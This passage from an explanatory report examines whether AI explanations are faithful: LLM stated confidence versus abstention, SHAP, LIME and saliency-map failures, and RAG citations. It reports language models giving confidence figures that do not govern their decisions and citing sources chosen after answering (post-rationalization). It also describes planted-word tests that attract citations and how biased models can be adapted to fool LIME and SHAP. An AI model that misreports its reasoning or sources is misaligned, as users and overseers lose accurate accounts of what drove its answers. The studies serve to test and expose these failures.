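In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was right on 69.1% of those it answered, compared with 63.7% of all questions in the first phase. It was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain when its first-phase confidence was ten points higher, an effect roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty. In all four models, stated confidence improved predictions of abstention, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the recalibrated probability did.

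In the third phase, Gemma 3 abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Steering didn't make the model know more, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme.

A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each of several intermediate steps, attributed 67.1% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the real answers. It attributed another 26.2% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. The method doesn't make the shares add up to 100%. The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks because abstaining was one of the five options, so moving probability away from it is very close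 to deciding not to abstain. The researchers also built the steering direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which that preference was slight, so steering may have acted partly on willingness to abstain. They derived the direction from option probabilities, not from the confidence number the model states, so this phase provides little evidence about the stated number.

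In the fourth phase the models did respond to the threshold, but not in the way the instruction described. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues fitted a line that gives the threshold at which the model abstains half the time:

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

With a confidence of 80%, this comes to about 46%. A model that followed the rule exactly would start abstaining only when the threshold passed 80%, so GPT-4o was far too cautious. Part of the mismatch may come from how confidence was measured. The model was instructed to rate itself silently, but the analysis used option probabilities, and the two measures correlated only at about 0.3 to 0.4. The slope also varied a lot between models, from 0.66 for Gemma 3 to 1.05 for DeepSeek and 1.49 for Qwen.

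### Commitment and correctness

A later experiment, Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), is better suited to studying the stated number. It had models answer a question and state their confidence, with no mention of abstaining. Each model then saw its own answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Four models answered directly (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B), and four reasoned first (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode).

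Stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model committed to an answer than of whether the answer was right. The difference in AUROC averaged 0.16. For example, if stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.60, it would typically predict commitment with an AUROC of about 0.76. Token probabilities showed no such difference on average.

The difference proves little on its own, because it could arise even if a model's stated confidence were an honest estimate of correctness. If the model withheld every answer below 70%, for example, the number would predict withholding perfectly but correctness only roughly, since some answers at 90% are wrong and some at 50% are right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for and tested the remainder in the models that answer directly. The remainder still predicted the decision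 to commit, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance. If it had contained further evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both.

That argument depends on token probabilities capturing most of the evidence about correctness. They capture less of it in models that reason before answering, because the uncertainty is spread over a long text. In four of seven comparisons with reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. The advantage for commitment appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, but the argument that it reflects something other than evidence is stronger for models that answer directly.

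Evidence from inside the models fits this account. In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier read the model's state just after the answer, before the model had seen any option to abstain. It predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was correct. Kumaran also extracted a steering direction from stated confidence at that point and removed what it shared with token probabilities. Steering the model towards low confidence along this direction made it abstain more often. This answers much of the objection to the earlier steering result, because the new direction did not come from a contrast that included the abstain option. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, probably because Gemma 4 rarely abstained anyway.

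In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) independently found a similar split in three open models and four datasets. The directions for stated confidence and calibration were at right angles, so a model can move along one without moving along the other.

A chatbot's "90% sure" is a fairly good sign that the model would keep its answer and a weaker sign that the answer is true. The number is still somewhat informative about truth, since AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.51 to 0.77 across the models, question sets and prompts.

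### When wrong answers cost more

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models with a given level of confidence are less willing to answer when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. Their test, RiskEval, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. The prompt includes the value of λ, which ranges up to 100.

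Let c be the model's confidence in its answer. The expected score from answering is

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ

Answering is worthwhile when this is at least 0, the score for abstaining, so the model should answer if

c ≥ λ ÷ (1 + λ)

For a confidence of 0.76 the rule works out as follows:

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
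| 1 | 0.50 | +0.52 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.04 | Answer |
| 10 | 0.91 | −1.64 | Abstain |
| 100 | 0.99 | −23.24 | Abstain |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a reasoning model, stated an average confidence of 0.76 on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. At penalties of 10 and above, the model should usually have abstained, but its decisions matched the rule only 11.9% of the time.

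Wang and colleagues call this share of matching decisions policy consistency. Six of the ten models they tested illustrate the range. The scores below are points divided by 1 + λ, so that scores under different penalties can be compared. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a simple program had applied the rule to its stated confidence.

| Model (penalties of 10 and above) | Average stated confidence | Policy consistency | Score from its own decisions | Score with the rule applied |
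|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.761 | 0.119 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.935 | 0.492 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.619 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The other four models, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3n, did no better. All ten kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose, when they should have declined more often. Their stated confidence correctly stayed about the same, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right.

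High policy consistency does not show good judgment. A model that always answered and always claimed to be 100% sure would have perfect consistency and a very low score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most consistent of the ten models, comes close to this. Its stated confidence was so much higher than its accuracy that even perfect use of the rule would have left it with a large loss. A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0, higher than every score in the table. The score in the last column therefore depends on the quality of the stated confidence as well as on how the program uses it. *BAS* proposes a related measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score, which covers both by adding up the results of answering or abstaining over a range of risk thresholds.

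### Why the two sets of results differ

In one line of work, models' confidence drives their decision to abstain, while in the other, models state their doubts and answer anyway. One possible reason is that models were given the threshold in the fourth phase of the abstention experiment, but had to derive it from the penalty in RiskEval. Models of this kind can probably do the algebra, which is easy, but they may not attempt it. An explicit threshold can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-4o skipped more than half the questions in the second phase, where it had no threshold. Wang and colleagues also added an instruction to use confidence in deciding whether to abstain, but it didn't help much. The obvious experiment would be to give a model both a penalty and the threshold that follows from it, which neither study did.

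The format of the questions explains less. The abstention experiment used multiple choice, while Humanity's Last Exam mostly calls for open answers. But consistency also collapsed at high penalties on GPQA Diamond, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. Kumaran also tested reasoning models on open-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Across all the tests, abstention rates ranged from 4% to 46%, and every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

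How often a model abstains depends heavily on how its instructions are worded. With the instructions that worked for GPT-4o in the fourth phase, Gemma 3 abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of those instructions. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%, and the researchers used the paraphrase that made it abstain on every question at that threshold. They also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. Their results therefore describe how confidence guides abstention in models that abstain, under prompts that get them to do so. RiskEval used two prompts and did not look for one that worked for each model.

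The two studies also measured different things, which probably accounts for most of the conflict. Confidence can influence which questions a model skips even if the stakes don't influence how many it skips. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence is above 20% and abstains otherwise. Its confidence clearly drives its decisions, and steering its confidence up or down would change how often it abstains. Yet if it keeps the same cut-off when the penalty rises from 1 to 100, it will fail RiskEval badly.

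This matters for products that let an AI agent act alone when its stated confidence is high enough. The developer can't assume that the agent will become more careful when errors have worse consequences. A program outside the model can apply a stricter threshold, as in the last column of the table, but the threshold will only work as well as the stated confidence predicts errors.

### Stated beliefs and actions in games and betting

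Other studies compare models' stated beliefs with actions other than abstaining, such as placing bets. If a model puts an event at 70%, it should be willing to pay 55 cents, but not 85, for a bet that returns a dollar if the event happens. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence that models gave in static tests with their behaviour in interactive ones. The models' actions often contradicted their confidence when they bet on prediction markets, decided whether to use a tool or faced a user who challenged their answer.

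Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, asked for the belief and the action in the same response. The setting was a variant of chess in which each player can secretly transfer the king's role to another piece. On every turn the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece held the role. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces that it had given a probability of more than 50%, and only one of them was the right piece. Other models did better, although on very few captures:

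| Model | Correct high-confidence captures |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a larger token limit | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

The hidden piece was very hard to find. Even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal records did no better than assigning equal probabilities. Low confidence was therefore appropriate, but Flash-Lite stated high confidence. Its captures also had little to do with its stated beliefs. In the 91 captures where it had named at least two suspects, the captured piece was among them 26% of the time, close to the 29% predicted by Joshi's chance comparison. However, a player can have good reasons to take a piece that isn't the hidden king. The model could also win by accident. In one game it captured the right piece after giving it zero probability, which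 would be a success in a record of wins and losses.

Navigation tasks allow a cleaner comparison because the right move is known. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's belief about its situation from its internal state and inferred its preferences from its moves. The belief-action gap is the difference in value between the best move and the model's actual move, given that belief and those preferences. Over 3,194 decisions, the gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

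Reasoning therefore made the moves fit the estimated beliefs better. A clearer picture of the grid is unlikely to be the cause, because the model's position became harder to read from its internal state. The estimates are rough, since the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. In three failures that are easier to interpret, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, in a separate query, that the wall blocked the direction it had chosen.

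That pattern suggests that some models have the information they need but don't use it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) draws the same conclusion from games, and finds this gap both for beliefs that researchers read from models' internal states and for beliefs that models put into words. A belief read from an internal state might be a poor copy of what the model acts on, but that objection doesn't apply to a written belief, which is already there for the model to use.

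However, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities models state are relatively good measures of the beliefs that predict their actions, especially in highly capable models. It studied decisions that depend on an unknown fact with two possible values. The gap between stated confidence and decisions may be shrinking as models improve, at least for simple decisions like these. But RiskEval found the gap in reasoning models as well as in small ones, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, whose confidence was among the better predictors of its errors, had the lowest policy consistency of all. The newest models named in these experiments, such as Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the strongest available, so a developer who wants to rely on stated confidence has to test the current model with the prompt it will be given and the real consequences of errors.

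## Factor weights and heat maps shown as reasons

The factor lists and heat maps on many dashboards come from a separate program that examines the model after it has decided, whereas a language model's stated confidence comes from the model itself. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in a research prototype for assessing loans built from widely used parts. The prototype's model learned from loans made between 2007 and 2016, and it estimates the chance of default from 18 inputs. For one applicant from 2018, the output included a default probability of 61%, the label "High Risk", four factors that raised the risk and three that lowered it. The factor weights describe the model's raw output of 90%, which recalibration then lowered to 61%.

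### How LIME and SHAP produce a list of factors

CredWise gets its factors from a method called SHAP, which is easier to follow after its predecessor, LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* It imitates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near the case in question:

1. The program makes many altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a text.
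2. It runs the model on each copy and records the output.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are close to the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the recorded outputs and displays the weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME revealed a fault that the accuracy figure did not show. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

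LIME's weights describe the complicated model only as accurately as the simple model fits it. If the complicated model's output bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested measuring the fit and showing the result to the user. The features being weighted can also be the wrong kind. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of image regions can't explain why, because the sepia is everywhere.

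SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, starts from the model's average output. It divides the difference between that average and the output for this case among the inputs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) includes such a chart for a loan applicant with a predicted default risk of 18.5%, against an average of 11.9%, so the factors have to account for 6.6 percentage points. An input's share can depend on the order in which the program reveals the inputs, and SHAP therefore averages over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the formula from game theory, where it shares out winnings among players:

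φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the weight of input i, M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term f(S) is the model's expected output for a person when only the inputs in S are known. With two inputs, the fraction in the first bracket is always ½, so an input's weight is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second.

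The earlier loan model, which refuses applicants on postcode alone, is a good test. In this example, half of all applicants live in refused postcodes, but among those with low incomes the share is 80%. The applicant has a low income and lives in a refused postcode, and a refusal counts as 1. To calculate f(S), the program has to fill in the inputs that are not in S. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by filling them in from people who have the same values for the inputs in S. As a shortcut, they also allow treating the inputs as unrelated and filling in the missing ones from everybody.

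| | Filled in from similar applicants | Filled in from all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| f(nothing known) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f(postcode known) | 1 | 1 |
| f(income known) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| f(both known) | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of postcode | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35 | ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Weight of income | ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 |

The middle column attributes 30% of the refusal to income, which had no effect on it. The right-hand column matches the intervention test but, like that test, may rely on unrealistic files. A loan officer who sees only the chart can't tell which version the developer chose.

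Both versions have the three properties that make SHAP attractive to its users. The weights add up to the difference from the average, an absent input gets a weight of zero, and an input's weight never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of weights has all three properties once the developer has chosen how to fill in unknown inputs. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026) says these properties ensure the "fairness and reliability" of the explanations, but they can't, because the weights in the middle column have them too.

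### Heat maps and the randomisation test

An image has so many pixels that most heat maps rely on a quicker calculation, the gradient. It measures how much a class's score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. For a model whose score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradients are simply w₁ and w₂. Several popular methods modify this idea. Guided Backprop throws away negative values as it works backwards through the network, while Grad-CAM takes gradients at a late layer and colours broad regions. Integrated Gradients follows the image from a blank baseline, usually black, to its actual state:

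weight of a pixel = (pixel − baseline) × average gradient along the way

With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a weight of zero, even if its darkness was what decided the case.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output. By the last stage, nothing the network had learned about birds remained, so a map explaining why it labelled an image a junco, a small bird, should no longer have resembled the original map.

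| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed substantially |
| Guided Backprop, Guided Grad-CAM | The map barely changed, however many layers were random |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | The bird stayed visible, but the positive and negative signs were scrambled |

Another test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their Integrated Gradients maps still showed the object's shape clearly enough that an analyst might have accepted them as explanations.

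This happens partly because some methods multiply by the pixel values, which keeps the image visible in the map whatever the model has learned. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no model. People who see a bird's outline highlighted tend to conclude that the classifier relied on the bird, so these maps seem plausible even though they don't accurately show what drove the decision.

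Later studies were less critical of saliency maps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, including one version of SHAP, responds to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome depends on the images. When a picture contains a single object on a plain background, maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The study therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed this version of the test and marked the right object.

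Some methods did better than the first results suggested. But the test is easy to pass, since even a map of pure noise would pass if the noise changed with the weights. A pass therefore removes only one reason for someone reading a map over a medical scan to distrust it.

### A biased model with a harmless list

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can control which factors these methods list. They built models that decided purely by race or gender, then adapted them so that LIME and SHAP listed harmless factors instead. Both methods run the model on altered cases that often look unlike real ones, so a model can use harmless factors on those cases while still discriminating against real people.

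A biased model can be adapted so that LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations of its decisions. In a test on records of about 6,000 defendants in Florida, this changed the main factor shown from race to an irrelevant input for every defendant tested with LIME and for 84% with SHAP. SHAP was harder to manipulate, and the models adapted to do so also matched the original biased decision in only 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the data.

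An auditor's own intervention tests could fail in the same way if the altered files look artificial. Comparing decisions on real applicants of different races would still reveal the bias, because the developer wants the model to discriminate in real cases.

### Methods that disagree about the same decision

Explanation methods also contradict one another, which is a problem even for honest developers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan under one method and against refusing it under another.

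The researchers then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position. Agreement was much better between LIME and SHAP when they explained images by region, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between two gradient methods was 0.001.

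Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a scorecard might give 5 risk points for each missed payment and 1 for each existing loan. An applicant might have one missed payment, which is average, and six loans, compared with an average of two.

| Input | Gradient | SHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 5 | 5 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Existing loans | 1 | 1 × (6 − 2) = 4 |

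The gradient ranks missed payments first because one more would add the most points, while SHAP ranks the loans first because they are the whole reason this applicant scores above average. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader can't tell from a panel headed "main factors" which one it shows.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a complicated model has no true factor weights to compare an explanation with, so nobody can look up which explanation is right. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. Users would then see fewer conflicts, but the methods could still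 agree on a wrong answer.

### What the impossibility results rule out

People often read a factor list to learn what would happen if an input changed. The table below shows two models that estimate default risk from the number of credit cards an applicant has. Equal numbers of applicants have one, two and three cards.

| Cards | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 2 (this applicant) | 40% | 40% |
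| 3 | 45% | 5% |
| Average | 30% | 30% |
| SHAP weight of "2 cards" | +10 points | +10 points |

Models A and B produce identical displays, but cancelling a card lowers an applicant's predicted risk to 5% in model A and raises it to 45% in model B. The SHAP weight doesn't show which will happen, because SHAP weights only have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average.

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved more generally that for moderately flexible classes of models (neural networks are easily flexible enough), methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The result covers every method that is complete, meaning that the weights add up as SHAP's do, and linear, meaning that if a model is the sum of two others, its weights are the sums of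 theirs.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they fail on the models people use. It doesn't apply if the model is known to be a weighted sum, which can't bend the way models A and B do. It also doesn't count against using plain gradients for very small changes, since that is what a gradient measures. The most practical solution is to run the model again. Running it with one card and then with three would show the applicant everything the SHAP weight left out.

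Correlated inputs cause problems even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate weights for each input can't represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but that weights for whole groups can. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (placing every pair of inputs in order) at once. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model may rely on either of them, and retraining it can reverse their order, so their ranking is effectively random. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over several trained models. The average is more stable, but it no longer describes the one model that made the decision.

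This applies to CredWise, whose inputs include the interest rate, the lender's own sub-grade for the loan, the loan amount, the term and the monthly payment. The payment follows almost exactly from the amount, the rate and the term. Tiwari reports that the overall SHAP ranking was nearly the same in 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.9959. But both rankings came from the same trained model, so comparing them couldn't show whether retraining would reorder the factors. A ranking that misrepresented what drove the predictions could be just as stable, and Tiwari did not change the inputs to check for this.

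The top factor in 2018 was the interest rate. Lenders usually charge more when they already consider a borrower risky, so a rejected applicant would learn little from even a perfectly faithful list of factors. A high interest rate would also be an odd reason to give in countries where lenders must explain their decisions.

### What readers take from a correct chart

The best defence of SHAP is that its values are a correct answer to a precise question, and people mistake them for answers to other questions. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) provides good evidence that people do this. Nine people saw three kinds of explanation, including a SHAP chart, for a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They usually read the explicit information correctly, but when they needed something that the explanation didn't contain, they often invented an assumption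 about how it worked and reasoned from that. A typical mistake with factor charts is to conclude that an input with a negative weight should be increased, an inference that models A and B rule out.

Giving users more explanations, through either a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first tells users why the chart can't answer their question, and only then offers an explanation that can. In an experiment with 316 people, this clearly improved participants' ability to recognise conclusions that the chart didn't support. A short warning on the chart might achieve some of the same effect with less work, but the results suggest it would have to address the specific mistake.

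Misreading doesn't account for everything. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP weights with the measured effects of steering a language model along one feature at a time. It used 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal state into parts that people can often interpret.

| | Agreement on importance | Agreement on direction |
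|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 (not significant) |

SHAP was modestly informative about which features mattered but did not reliably show whether they pushed the output up or down. The linear classifier's own coefficients indicated direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. The scorecard suggests this is because a coefficient describes what happens when an input rises, whereas the sign of a SHAP weight also depends on whether the input is currently above or below average. SHAP may still help someone who only wants to know which factors to examine first, but anyone planning to act on a factor should test it.

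### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can read. If a lender uses the scorecard above and refuses anyone with 10 points or more, the display can show the whole calculation. One missed payment adds 5 points and six loans add 6, so the applicant has 11 points and is refused. This display is faithful because it shows the same calculation that produced the decision. It also resolves the disagreement between the gradient and SHAP results, because the reader can see both the rule and the applicant's figures.

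Ribeiro and colleagues note that even a formula as simple as a weighted sum is unreadable when it has hundreds or thousands of inputs. A short scorecard can still discriminate through a proxy such as postcode, although readers could at least see that postcode was a factor.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, but the size of the loss depends on the data. It tends to be small for tables with a modest number of meaningful columns, such as credit files, and large for raw images and text, where neural networks are much more accurate. A lender still has to measure it. CredWise's complex model had an AUROC of 0.71 and a Brier score of 0.127, only slightly better than the 0.133 from giving every applicant the average risk, so a simpler model would not have had much accuracy to lose. Tiwari didn't test a scorecard on the same loans, which would have shown how much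 accuracy it lost.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Such a proof would be very hard to produce, so the rule would probably keep black boxes out of almost all these decisions. A milder rule would require developers to train the best interpretable model they can and publish the difference in accuracy between it and the black box. This would take a lender little extra work, since the data and tests already exist.

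For images, a partial solution is to build the explanation into the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a classifier designed so that people can trace its output to separate patches of the image. Its heat maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, as they should. Such a map can show how much each patch contributed to the decision, but the reader still has to guess what the network found there.

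## Cited sources, influence rankings and written rationales

Factor weights suit a model that takes a row of numbers as input. For a chatbot or agent that answers from documents, products usually show links to sources, a ranking of the sources, or a few sentences explaining the answer. These are easier to read than a SHAP chart, but like the chart, they may not reflect what produced the answer.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

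Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds passages that may be relevant and the language model receives them before writing its answer. The model may also have learned the answer in training. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a question about the capital of Germany. Suppose the search returns a page that names Berlin as the capital, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the page. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the page. If the model instead used what it learned in training and then picked a page that matched, the citation is still correct, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The reader sees the same text in both cases. A model that picks sources this way could also cite a page about Berlin's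 nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

Under one definition, a citation is faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Most evaluations check only whether the document supports the statement.

Some products can't meet the causal condition. When software searches for support after the model has written its answer, as Gemini's double-check button did, the pages it finds did not influence the answer. A model that writes its citations along with its answer could be citing the sources it used, but nothing guarantees it.

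A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a statement is true, because they can open the page and check. Faithfulness (whether the answer actually relied on the cited source) matters more when the reader can't judge the document, as often happens in law and medicine, or needs to know what the answer depends on. For example, if a medical body withdraws a guideline, a clinic might want to find every answer that relied on it, and citations chosen after the answers were written would give it the wrong list.

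### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They had it answer questions people typed into a search engine, using passages from Wikipedia. Then they copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different document and ran the model again. A bare phrase is not evidence, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore it.

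Command R+ cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had marked the document as relevant but not cited it, 55% when it had cited the document for something else, and 12% when the document was random. The often-quoted "up to 57%" therefore comes from one model, one set of questions and the kind of document with the highest rate.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four question sets. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

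They also added a control, which measures how often the model would have cited the passage anyway:

attributable rate = citation rate with the planted words − citation rate without them

What the control changes depends on where the words go:

| Passage that receives the words | Citation rate without them | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, but not cited in the original answer | 0% | None |
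| Taken from a different question | 0.2% | Very small |
| Already cited for another sentence | 100%, if a citation anywhere in the answer counts | A raw rate of 79–90% becomes an effect of −10 to −21 points |

The top row is zero because removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model, which ran without randomness, repeats its original answer. In the bottom row, the researchers chose the passage because the answer already cited it, so the high raw rate only reflects that choice. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, planting had an effect of 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from this variant. They describe counting citations for the planted statement, so the control would probably not cancel their result, but they didn't run that control.

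In the main version of the test, which used passages the answer had not cited, the Qwen model followed the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on the three Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, but the combined figure is 145 of 1,123 claims, closer to one in eight.

The control subtracts nothing in this version, so it doesn't explain why 14% is so far below 57%. Part of the difference arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases in which the original statement reappeared. Counting the same way here would probably raise 14% to between 19% and 23%. The rules for citing may matter more. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, so it could add the altered document to the others. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the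 altered passage only in place of the right one. The models also differ in size and training.

Both figures measure how easily a few planted words can attract a citation, not how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. A model that answers from memory and then picks the right page to cite will pass the test if the planted words don't change its choice. Some of the cases counted as failures may also not be unfaithful. A model instructed to answer only from the passages could be following that instruction literally when it cites the cartoon summary, since the planted words are now in it. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection, but they didn't check any cases by hand to see how often it applies.

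They also tested whether training a search agent by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers makes its citations more faithful. Three agents built from the same Qwen model followed the planted words about as often as the original did. The study would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. Only an agent called R-Search differed significantly from the original, and it did worse, following the planted words 3.0 points more often on the web pages. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because the reward doesn't depend on which passage the agent cites. However, the agents had learned to run their own searches but were given five fixed passages in the test, so they might cite differently in normal use.

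Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause of such errors in a model's internal states. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as one about the capital of Uganda, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They patched internal states from one run into the other, as Kumaran and colleagues did to trace stated confidence. Changing the model's state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was worded the same in both runs. The model seems to mark the name as one that also appears in the document, and later use that mark to decide whether to cite.

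The state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences on the citation, though we would expect it to matter a great deal if the citation depended on how the model produced its answer. This supports the idea that models match names, and it would explain why a few planted words can change a citation. The evidence is indirect because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they couldn't measure how far answering and citing overlap. They also studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time.

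### A panel that ranks sources by influence

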